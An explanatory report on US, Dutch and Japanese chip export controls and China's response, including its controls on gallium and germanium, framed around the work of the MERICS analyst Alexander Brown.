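# Alexander Brown on US Chip Export Controls and China's Response

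## Who Alexander Brown is and how chip export controls work

Alexander Brown is a senior analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin. He works on China's foreign economic policy and its industrial policy, meaning the subsidies, state funds and public purchasing a government uses to build up chosen industries. Both fields are relevant to the contest over computer chips, in which both sides use export controls. These are rules that ban the sale of listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a government licence for it. The contest sharpened in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China of the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines used to make them. The Netherlands and Japan later added their own rules. In 2023 China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics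 and defence, a move many observers saw as a reply. China has also stepped up its long-running effort to make its own chips.

### Brown's post and publications

Brown came to MERICS from APCO Worldwide, a communications consultancy, where he was an associate consultant and project consultant in Frankfurt and Beijing. His MERICS staff profile, *Alexander Brown*, also lists a master's degree from Peking University focused on international political economy and a bachelor's degree in politics and international relations from the University of Melbourne. His training is in political economy rather than electronics or trade law, and his publications reflect that.

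Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set up the institute in 2013, gave it its name and provides its core funding. Some of its technology research also receives public money. For example, Germany's Foreign Office helped fund *China's semiconductor ecosystem* (2021), a joint project of MERICS and Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, another Berlin think tank. In March 2021 the Chinese government sanctioned MERICS in retaliation for European Union sanctions over Xinjiang. It is unclear whether the sanctions on MERICS are still in force.

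Most of Brown's output is regular monitoring of Chinese policy. Since January 2022 he has co-written more than thirty issues of *MERICS China Industries*, a newsletter in which a small team summarises new policy documents from Beijing and comments on each. His usual co-author was Gregor Williams (formerly Gregor Sebastian) until mid-2023 and has been Andreas Mischer since autumn 2024. Brown also co-wrote thirteen quarterly reviews of the Chinese economy from January 2022 to July 2026, with colleagues such as Max Zenglein, François Chimits and Mischer.

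Brown's longer reports are fewer and show his own interests. In August 2023 he, Chimits and Williams published a study of the "Little Giants", small high-tech firms that the Chinese state certifies and helps to finance. A report on state support for medical technology, written with four colleagues, followed in November 2023. He returned to the Little Giants alone in *The Accelerator State*, a policy brief for a University of California institute (Brown, 2024). He then wrote a report on biotechnology with Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau in April 2025 and one on China's 15th Five-Year Plan with Mischer in July 2026. He also wrote a study of green hydrogen with Nis Grünberg and discussed the subject in the MERICS video *Alexander Brown on how industrial policy adds momentum to China’s push*. The subjects of his short comments include the Little Giants (February 2022), overinvestment in solar panels (December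 2024), the wind-turbine maker Ming Yang (December 2025) and the new five-year plan (February 2026).

Chip export controls are missing from that list. No title under Brown's name in MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology*, the institute's catalogue for his field, is about them, and the press does not seem to have quoted him on the controls, on Huawei, ASML or Nvidia, or on gallium and germanium. What he does have is a share in three newsletter issues that touch on chips:

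- MERICS's *China's competition-based research model + Tax benefits for chips and machinery + Metaverse*, of October 2023, covers a tax rule that lets chip companies deduct 120 percent of their research spending instead of 100. The comment expects the change to play only a small role.
- MERICS's *China Industries* (2023), the issue of 1 November, describes the US controls as both a driver of China's plan for more computing power and an obstacle to it.
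- MERICS's *New roadmap for future industries + Data as a factor of production*, of February 2024, deals with chips for cars.

Each of these issues had between three and five authors, and MERICS does not indicate who wrote which item. Antonia Hmaidi, whose listed fields include semiconductors, co-wrote the first and third. Wendy Chang and Rebecca Arcesati, who both write often on chips and AI, co-wrote the second. Quoting any of the three passages as Brown's personal view would be a mistake.

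Those same colleagues, Hmaidi, Chang and Arcesati, write most of what MERICS publishes on the export controls. Arcesati and Hmaidi published a comment on 20 October 2022, within two weeks of the American rule. *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Hmaidi, 2024) describes how the telecoms company came to lead China's effort in chips. A month later, Hmaidi argued that Washington's gradual tightening was helping China to work around the restrictions. Chang has followed Chinese AI chips and the trade in Nvidia's processors through 2025 and 2026. Brown's work matters for understanding China's response, particularly the industrial policy with which Beijing tries to make foreign suppliers dispensable.

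### How countries depend on one another for chips

A chip starts as a design. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia arrange billions of transistors, the microscopic switches that do the calculating, using specialised software and often ready-made circuit blocks licensed from other companies. American firms lead in AI processors and design software, while Arm, the best-known supplier of circuit blocks, is British. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, the largest. Samsung in South Korea is the other Asian firm that makes the most advanced chips.

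Inside the factory, machines lay thin films on a silicon disc, print a pattern on them with light, etch the pattern into the film, inspect the result and repeat the process for the next layer. The finished disc then goes to another plant, which cuts it into individual chips, tests them and puts them in protective packages. According to MERICS's *Semiconductors*, China leads in assembling, testing and packaging and is a major producer of chips made with older technology, but it lags in advanced chips and lacks the tools to make them.

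Those tools come mostly from three countries. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands supply most of the equipment in an advanced factory. None of them makes the full set, so a manufacturer needs machines from several. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the controls cause the most heated argument in this industry. China's imports of chipmaking machinery rose by 14 percent in 2023, to nearly 40 billion dollars, and every machine on a control list is a sale that an American, Japanese or Dutch company may lose.

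The tightest bottleneck in the chain is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. A factory without them can still get finer features from a DUV machine by splitting a pattern into parts and exposing the same layer once for each, a technique called multiple patterning. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error, so fewer usable chips come off each disc. The method works up to a point. SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, has made "7-nanometre" chips for Huawei without EUV. The term "7-nanometre" names a generation of manufacturing and no longer measures any one part of the chip. TSMC had reached that generation in 2018.

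Other countries, in turn, depend on China for raw materials such as gallium and germanium. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* puts China's share of the world's primary gallium at 98 percent. *Keeping value chains at home*, a MERICS report (Arcesati, Chimits and Hmaidi 2024), puts China's share of both gallium and germanium at around 90 percent. AI processors are made mostly of silicon, which is abundant. Gallium is used mainly in other kinds of semiconductor, such as those in radar, power electronics and LEDs, and germanium in fibre optics and infrared lenses. A shortage of the two metals would therefore hurt defence and electronics manufacturers sooner than Nvidia. The raw metals also need a good deal of processing before use, which gives companies outside China some room to build their own capacity, though not quickly.

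### Why AI depends on advanced chips

Training a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying huge tables of numbers. Many circuits can share this work at the same time, so AI developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), which contain thousands of small arithmetic units. Finer manufacturing fits more transistors on a chip and reduces the electricity each calculation uses. Speed also depends on how quickly memory supplies data to the processor, so modern AI chips have stacks of high-bandwidth memory right next to the GPU. This memory is another product that a few firms dominate: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Data centres link thousands of these chips with fast connections so that they can work on one model together.

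A country that cannot buy the best chips can try to use more of the weaker ones. Huawei has taken this approach. Wendy Chang of MERICS pointed out in December 2025 that Huawei's alternative to Nvidia relies on networking, which requires more chips for the same performance, and that Chinese factories were expected to produce only a fraction of the chips needed to meet domestic demand. Using more chips also takes more electricity. The controls on finished chips and the controls on chipmaking machines therefore reinforce each other. With free access to the machines, China could make enough chips to compensate for their lower quality. The machines would matter much less for its compute, the processing power available for training and running AI models, if it could buy finished chips freely.

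### Licences and the foreign direct product rule

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter first checks whether its product is on the control list, which describes goods by technical characteristics such as processing speed. It then checks the destination and the customer. If the combination requires a licence, the exporter applies for one, and officials approve the sale, approve it with conditions or refuse it. The published policy for a category of goods often determines the outcome in advance. Under a "presumption of denial", an application has little chance, and the licence requirement amounts to a ban.

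Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, distinguish controls by what triggers them. A list-based control applies to particular products, an end-user control to particular buyers, and an end-use control to particular purposes. Companies can get around a list by designing products that fall just below its technical threshold. Blacklisted buyers can purchase through subsidiaries or middlemen that are not on the blacklist. An end-use control depends on the seller knowing, or at least suspecting, what will happen to the goods after delivery.

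The technical thresholds also exclude most of the chip trade from the controls. A February 2024 MERICS newsletter by Brown, Groenewegen-Lau and Hmaidi gives the example of cars. A Chinese electric or hybrid car contains 1,459 chips on average, and China makes only about a tenth of the car chips it uses. The US controls do not directly affect this trade, because car chips seldom need the most advanced processes.

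An ordinary export control applies only to goods that leave the country, so it doesn't cover an AI chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Shenzhen. The foreign direct product rule extends American licensing to goods made abroad with US technology. Under this rule, a foreign manufacturer needs a licence from Washington when two conditions hold, even if the product contains no American parts. First, the product must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is the direct product of such technology or software. Second, the seller must know that the product is bound for a country, company or use that the rule names.

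In 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers, when 33 of the company's 92 core suppliers were American. Suppliers elsewhere could still sell to Huawei, and factories in Asia kept making the chips it designed. In May 2020 Washington applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, so those factories also needed American permission because they used American machines and software. The October 2022 rule extended the approach tested on Huawei to all of China.

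The rule reaches so far because of the division of labour in the industry. According to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability to Purchase*, an article on the 2022 measures, all high-end chips have some direct or indirect connection to the United States, and China had no substitutes of equal quality at the time. A foreign company that ignores the rule risks penalties and the loss of the American tools it works with, which few chipmakers could survive. But the rule is powerful only as long as those tools are hard to replace, and each use of it gives Chinese buyers and some foreign suppliers a reason to look for equipment with no American technology.

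A government can also loosen a licensing system without changing the list. According to *The Trump Administration’s New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the United States has allowed exports of certain advanced chips to China since January 2026, under conditions that include first bringing the chips into the United States and paying a 25 percent tariff there. But Chang wrote for MERICS that, by March, further security reviews had reportedly held up some of the shipments.

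ASML builds EUV machines in the Netherlands, and the Dutch government decides whether to license their export. The company has had to apply for a licence to sell them since 2019, and the Warsaw research centre OSW notes that this requirement has in practice stopped all sales to China. The Netherlands didn't need to pass a law banning the sales because the government never granted a licence.

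## The US controls of October 2022 and the Dutch and Japanese rules

For years the United States tried, with weak results, to keep its best chips from the Chinese military while still selling them to Chinese companies. In 2015 the Obama administration blocked Intel from selling high-end Xeon processors to military supercomputer centres such as China's National University of Defense Technology. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, direct sales stopped, but shell companies kept buying the chips and the university built new supercomputers with them. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration stopped trying to distinguish civilian from military buyers and set technical limits that apply to every customer in China, including American companies with data centres there.

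### The rule of 7 October 2022

A chip needed a licence if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition applied to processors designed to work together by the thousand in a data centre, so a fast chip for a games console, which works alone, did not need a licence. Applications for chips above the limit faced a presumption of denial, and the foreign direct product rule extended the licence requirement to chip designers outside the United States.

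A ban on finished chips alone might have helped China's own designers, who had struggled to win customers from Nvidia. One estimate that CSIS cites gave Nvidia 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. The rest of the rule was meant to close off that opportunity. Factories anywhere in the world that use American software or machines, which is nearly all of them, may not make high-end AI chips for Chinese designers without a licence. That left China's own factories, and here the rule set a threshold for each main type of chip:

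- for logic chips, which do the calculating, a transistor design called FinFET, in practice the 16-nanometre generation or finer;
- for short-term memory (DRAM), 18 nanometres or finer;
- for long-term memory (NAND), 128 layers or more.

Eleven types of machine are useful only for making chips beyond these thresholds, and no Chinese-owned factory can expect a licence for them. A much longer list covers machines that can make both old and new chips, and access to these depends on the factory. SMIC can buy them for its 28-nanometre plants but not for its 14-nanometre plants. The rule was more lenient towards foreign-owned plants in China, whose applications officials would review case by case. Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers soon received one-year authorisations to keep buying. The rule also covered American components that a Chinese company could use to build its own chipmaking equipment.

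The rule also requires "US persons", meaning American individuals and companies, to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China or passing on the relevant know-how. Engineers from equipment suppliers are often on site at chip factories to repair machines and solve problems, and a factory that loses them may have to slow down.

The official justification linked the controls to China's nuclear weapons and missile programmes. CSIS attributes that emphasis partly to law, since many export control powers apply only to weapons of mass destruction, and sees a broader aim in the rule's design. Washington had traditionally tried to keep China about two generations of chips behind, but CSIS argues that it was now trying to push China's industry back below the level it had already reached, which CSIS calls "strangling with an intent to kill". The treatment of SMIC supports this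 reading. The company had only begun mass production at 14 nanometres that year, eight years after Intel, and the rule cut off the plants making those chips even from older American equipment. CSIS expected such plants to slow or stop for lack of parts and support, but this was too confident, as SMIC later made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei.

### Why Washington needed the Netherlands and Japan

American companies lead in deposition, etching and process control, but they do not make advanced lithography machines. Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto silicon, and in 2019 Dutch and Japanese companies held more than 99 percent of the world market for them. Foreign companies, above all ASML, therefore still controlled the most important bottleneck after the US rule.

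The other weakness was that foreign companies could replace the American machines too. Tokyo Electron already competes with Applied Materials and Lam Research in etching and deposition. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that such a company previously had little reason to enter every market American companies dominated, because developing a rival machine could cost billions of dollars and win only a small, unprofitable share. With American sellers shut out of China, the same investment might have been profitable. CSIS judged that China would need decades to replace the missing machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. American companies would then have lost revenue and faced stronger competitors, while China kept its access to advanced tools.

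The same reasoning supports aligning export controls in general. Without alignment, each government has a reason to keep its own rules loose, because strict rules would only shift sales to foreign competitors.

The United States acted first because Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could in anticipation of controls, and because the administration wanted to show its allies that it would bear costs itself before asking them to do so. In late January 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a deal, which some officials preferred to call an "understanding" because details remained open. The governments published no text, probably to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. People with knowledge of the talks told CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict exports of advanced lithography machines and to keep their companies from filling the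 gaps left by American suppliers.

### What the two allies covered and left out

The Dutch government published its rule on 30 June 2023. It required ASML to get a licence to export its newer immersion DUV machines, which print finer lines by placing a film of water between the lens and the silicon. The rule also covered certain deposition tools from another Dutch company, ASM International. MERICS's *EU Council summit + Export controls + Foreign relations law* reported that officials expected only 20 to 25 applications a year. The text didn't mention China, though few doubted that China was the target. The rule didn't cover ASML's older immersion machines or any of its simpler DUV models.

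Japan's rule took effect on 23 July 2023 and added 23 types of equipment to the national control list. It was broader than the Dutch rule because Japanese companies make a wider range of machines, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography, several of which Tokyo Electron makes. Like the Dutch rule, it avoided naming China. Both rules were list-based, so unlike the American controls, they did not restrict what citizens could do for a Chinese factory or block sales of ordinary machines to a plant because it also made advanced chips. A Chinese factory could still buy much of what it needed from both countries.

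Washington was already considering how to close that gap on its own. Media reports described a plan to bar six Chinese factories from buying foreign equipment with even a small share of American technology, which could have stopped sales of ASML's older machines. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS warned that any further unilateral use of extraterritorial instruments "would not go down well in Europe" after months of difficult negotiations. She said it could also make it harder for the European Commission to persuade reluctant governments such as Germany's to coordinate export controls more closely. The MERICS brief quotes her on the Dutch rule and her colleague Jacob Gunter on minerals, but it doesn't quote Brown, whose closest link to these events is the November 2023 newsletter he co-wrote.

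### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, the US took the step Arcesati had warned about. A revised rule required American licenses for some of ASML's older immersion machines when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories, however little American content they contained. The Dutch government objected to the method more than to the restriction. In September 2024, it brought the same models under its own licensing, so that ASML would apply to the Dutch government for licenses instead of to Washington.

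The same revision closed a gap in the limit on chips. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia had designed the A800 for China, a version of its A100 with the same processing speed but connections of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, which put it just outside the rule. The 2023 revision dropped the condition on connection speed and relied on "total processing performance", which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 and A800 perform about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, above the new limit of 4,800. The revision also added a test of performance relative to chip area, which covered some smaller chips that designers could otherwise have combined.

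In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 entities to the Entity List. It also wrote new foreign direct product rules for equipment, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands from the main one because both had comparable controls.

In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

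### Did other countries' exports rise?

If the case for alignment is right, a country that restricts sales on its own should lose business to suppliers elsewhere. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) provide the best available test in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They collected monthly export figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia, in 32 product categories along the chip supply chain. They matched these with four rounds of US controls, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023, when the revision described above took effect. They left out the early measures against Huawei because those targeted particular companies rather than all shipments of a product to China.

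The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares how exports of the controlled products to China changed with how exports changed for products and destinations that the controls did not affect. The paper applies it separately to American exports and to those of the other exporters, adjusting for monthly shocks to trade between each pair of places and for changes in each exporter's supply of each product.

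Bonnet and colleagues found that the controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21 percent, but they found no statistically significant change in American equipment exports. Equipment exports from the other places rose by an average of 66.2 percent, or about 11.45 billion dollars above the annual average before the controls, with increases of 139 percent for the European Union and 65 percent for Japan. The rise began about eight months after the controls and persisted. Taiwan's exports of both chips and equipment fell instead, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its close integration with the American industry.

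These figures fit part of the case for alignment. Suppliers outside the United States sold far more to China after Washington acted, and the authors conclude that multilateral coordination may work better than unilateral controls. But alignment in the form it took in 2023 did not stop the growth. The October 2022 round was associated with a 28 percent increase in other countries' equipment exports, and the November 2023 round, which came after the Dutch and Japanese rules were in force, was associated with a 74.2 percent increase.

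One likely reason for the increase is that the allied rules covered only the more advanced machines. The trade categories in the study are too coarse to separate a restricted immersion machine from an older model that ASML could sell freely. Chinese companies were also stockpiling in case the rules became tighter. American equipment exports show no clear fall, so much of the increase must have been additional demand rather than orders that European and Japanese companies took over from American ones.

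That demand is also the main weakness of the estimate. China was subsidising new factories throughout these years, and the study's adjustments cannot fully separate a surge in Chinese orders for machines from the effect of controls on the same machines. The study therefore gives better evidence that China bought more outside the US than that the US rules caused all of the increase. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their own rules, and the study does not show governments loosening theirs to win orders.

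### Looser rules for some chips, and the MATCH Act

In January 2026 the Trump administration began licensing some advanced chips for China case by case, under the tariff and routing conditions described earlier. The main one is Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell processors. The licenses have led to little trade so far. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed H200 and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

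Congress has been moving in the other direction. In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, the bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines. The bill would cover more DUV machines than the Dutch rules do. The servicing restrictions are the more immediate threat because they would affect machines that Chinese factories already own and cannot easily maintain without the manufacturer.

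The trade figures suggest a gap between American and allied rules, which supporters want to close. Critics raise both legal and practical objections. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot control goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than 40 countries on dual-use exports, and that new controls on DUV machines would need lengthy legislation. Both governments adopted national controls in 2023, so this overstates the obstacle. The paper's practical objections are stronger. The Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements, and 150 days is a short time to negotiate a new one. CSIS also points out that China's main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML's machines. Cutting off their access to these machines during a worldwide memory shortage could raise costs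 for the AI data centres that Washington wants built.

ASML would bear much of the direct cost. China provided 27 percent of its revenue in 2025, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) quotes the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, telling parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might lose its Chinese business altogether. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that a ban would only make Chinese competitors build their own machines faster. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but the same worry appears in CSIS's analysis.

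Arcesati's 2023 forecast now looks right about the mood in Europe but less certain about its consequences. On 30 November 2026, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on Politico's coverage. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Germany, which Arcesati had named as reluctant to coordinate, has its own reasons to side with the Dutch, since two of ASML's key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. American pressure has united these governments against the bill, but Europe is still some way from a common system of controls.

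Despite the objections, the bill's supporters sought to attach it to the annual defence bill together with two other measures, Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the package on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes his approval as the last that congressional leaders needed. By then negotiators had softened the servicing terms, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of facing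 an outright ban. On 4 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, so none of the three measures was law.

### Remote access to compute

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, for example by renting computing time in a data centre in Malaysia and training a model there over the internet. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is intended to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

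The rule applies to sales of the chips themselves. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, counted across linked data centres. Nvidia's H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. That is small compared with the clusters that train leading models, but large enough not to affect ordinary cloud customers.

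The obligation continues after the original sale. An operator that later starts renting chips to a Chinese company above the threshold may also need a licence for that change of use. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The control relies on what sellers and operators know about their customers, so much of its effect will depend on how carefully they check who owns a company and how its data centres are connected.

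The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk of diversion to China, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The controls already apply, but the government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the details. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal are open to challenge. Beijing promised "necessary measures" before the rule took effect, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026).

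## China's restrictions on gallium and germanium and the measures that followed

China first acted against an American chip company in May 2023, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced that products from the memory maker Micron had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. Micron lost customers, but the ban did not deprive the United States of any goods it needed. Six weeks later, China moved to control goods that other countries buy from it. On 3 July, three days after the Dutch government published its equipment rule, China's Ministry of Commerce and customs administration announced that exporters of gallium, germanium and some of their compounds would need licences from 1 August, as Wang and Zhang reported in *China Slaps Export Restrictions on Two Critical Metals* (2023).

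### Two by-products

Most gallium goes into compounds such as gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, which handle high frequencies or high power better than silicon. Wafers of gallium compounds made up 83 percent of American gallium imports in 2024, according to *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, a study by the Indian think tank Takshashila. Silicon can replace gallium arsenide in solar cells and some phone amplifiers, but makers of military electronics have no easy substitute. Germanium is also used in solar cells, radiation detectors and infrared equipment, though a special glass can replace it in some of the infrared equipment.

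Jacob Gunter of MERICS pointed out in July 2023 that refiners get gallium from a by-product of aluminium production and germanium from a by-product of zinc refining. China makes over half the world's aluminium and a third of its zinc. Gallium brings in a tiny part of an aluminium company's revenue, so a higher gallium price gives the company little reason to expand.

Estimates of China's share depend on what is counted. The MERICS figures from July 2023, which include recycled metal, are 86 percent for gallium and about two-thirds for germanium. *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister 2025), a study for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, gives 95 percent of refined gallium and 92 percent of refined germanium. Takshashila puts the germanium share at 60 percent. The evidence for a near-monopoly is therefore much stronger for gallium than for germanium.

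### What a licence lets officials do

A Chinese exporter needs permission to sell gallium or germanium to each customer, and the ministry decides based on who the buyer is and how it will use the metal. ORF America's *China's Critical Mineral Export Controls* explains that foreign buyers have to supply details of that use and then wait for the licence. Licensing lets officials approve, delay or refuse individual orders without announcing any policy, whereas a ban visibly stops all sales to a country. The applications also show officials which foreign companies depend on the metal.

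The legal basis for the licences is China's Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020 and covers dual-use goods. Gallium and germanium also fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, so Beijing could present its rule as ordinary arms control. But Arcesati and colleagues describe a system that foreign companies find hard to predict. None of the available control lists is complete, and the blacklist of foreign users is secret. From 2020 to 2023 the Swedish battery company Northvolt could not get artificial graphite from China, while Chinese battery makers building plants in Hungary could get it.

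China has a second system for controlling exports of civilian technology, which explicitly serves economic security. The commerce ministry used it in December 2023 to ban exports of the technology for making rare-earth magnets. It had considered a similar ban for solar panels but dropped the idea after Chinese companies and experts warned that some foreign competitors were already restarting production.

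The same caution may explain why Beijing picked these two metals. Arcesati and colleagues compare them with silicon carbide, a promising chip material. China supplies 44 percent of world silicon carbide exports, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all buy a lot of it. Restricting it would have led foreign customers to avoid an industry that China is still building, a risk that is smaller with raw metals.

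Gunter argued at the time that the United States and its partners had the technology to replace Chinese supply, but would need time and "a lot of support" to do so. He said that producing much more gallium and germanium would require vast increases in aluminium and zinc output, which would lead to overcapacity and environmental damage. Brown did not co-write the series on rare-earth controls that MERICS published in 2025.

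### Exports, prices and trade routes

Wachtmeister tested the effects using Chinese customs records and prices from Argus, a company that tracks commodity markets. For gallium and germanium, he compared average monthly exports from January 2022 to June 2023 with those from January 2024 to October 2025, leaving out the six unsettled months in between. He made similar comparisons for minerals whose export China restricted later. The price column shows peak European prices, so average increases were smaller.

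| Product | Change in China's export volume | Peak rise in European price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gallium, raw metal | −66% | 365% |
| Gallium, worked metal | −4% | no figure |
| Germanium, worked metal | −60% | 400% |
| Antimony, raw metal | −94% | 437% |
| Dysprosium oxide (a rare earth) | −29% | 289% |
| Rare-earth magnets | +25% | no figure |

Before the controls, most of China's raw gallium went to the Netherlands. Those shipments stopped in August 2023, as did all gallium and germanium shipments to the United States. Beijing had not officially singled out any country, but the licences worked as an unannounced ban on exports to two of the three countries behind the chip controls. It is less clear whether exports to Japan also stopped. Arcesati and colleagues, writing in August 2024, found that raw gallium and germanium exports to Japan had ended too. Wachtmeister's longer series shows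 some raw gallium reaching Japan, Germany and South Korea before exports to all countries largely stopped in 2025.

Belgium, home to the refiner Umicore, bought much more Chinese germanium after the controls, until shipments fell to zero in May 2025. Belgium and Canada together supply over 93 percent of American imports of germanium dioxide. Some Chinese germanium may therefore have reached American customers after processing in Belgium, although the trade figures don't track individual batches.

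Gallium became much more expensive in Europe than in China. Wachtmeister suggests that Western stockpiling and a preference for non-Chinese metal explain part of the gap. The gap lets factories in China buy materials for less than their foreign competitors, and the small fall in worked gallium fits a policy of keeping more of the processing at home. The controls thus overlap with industrial policy, which is Brown's field, but he has not stated this connection, which is inferred from his wider work.

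A before-and-after comparison cannot show what exports would have been without the controls. The licences are still the obvious cause of the first drop, because exports stopped suddenly in August 2023. The later declines are harder to attribute because demand and stockpiles were also changing.

### Did American manufacturers run short?

Takshashila looked at American buyers and reasoned that the controls succeeded only if their consumption fell and they could not find substitutes. It treated higher prices as lesser damage. For gallium, it used annual figures from the US Geological Survey, a government agency. Reported consumption dipped in 2023 but rose slightly in every other year, even under the outright ban of 2025.

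Imports changed more than consumption did. American imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell from 424,000 kilograms in 2022 to 163,000 in 2023 and 110,000 in 2025. Chinese wafers made up less than 5 percent of these imports by the time the controls began, so the loss of Chinese shipments can directly explain little of the fall. Imports of gallium metal more than tripled by volume in 2025, and Takshashila believes that American companies used the metal to make more of their own wafers.

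The United States had also begun to rely less on Chinese gallium before Beijing restricted exports. China supplied 55 percent of US gallium metal from 2016 to 2019 but only 21 percent from 2019 to 2022, as Canada, Japan and Germany supplied more. Takshashila attributes the recovery of metal imports in 2024 to Chinese exporters obtaining licences, but Wachtmeister's customs data contradict this, showing no Chinese gallium going to the United States after July 2023. The metal must have come from other countries, though some may have originally come from China.

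The case for germanium is weaker because the Geological Survey does not publish comparable consumption figures. American imports of germanium metal rose by 57 percent in 2023, stayed high in 2024 and fell by two-thirds in 2025. Takshashila infers that companies used earlier purchases, recycled scrap and the national stockpile. That is plausible, but stocks run down, so a few good years do not show that the country can manage indefinitely without Chinese supply.

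Higher prices alone did limited harm. American companies spent only about 4 million dollars on imported gallium metal in 2024, so even a fourfold price increase is small for a chipmaker. The Geological Survey estimated that a total ban on both metals could cost the economy 3.4 billion dollars. That figure is much larger because a factory that cannot get a material may be unable to make its product at all.

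Gunter's forecast was most accurate about new production. In autumn 2025 the US Department of Energy offered $6 million for research on recovering gallium from aluminium and zinc processing, which no American company had done on a commercial scale for almost 40 years. The Pentagon then awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will extract gallium from industrial waste. These projects are small and at an early stage, and they depend on public money, as he expected. But they take gallium from existing material, so new supply may not need the vast expansion of aluminium and zinc production that he described. He also said little about buying from other suppliers, which was the quickest remedy.

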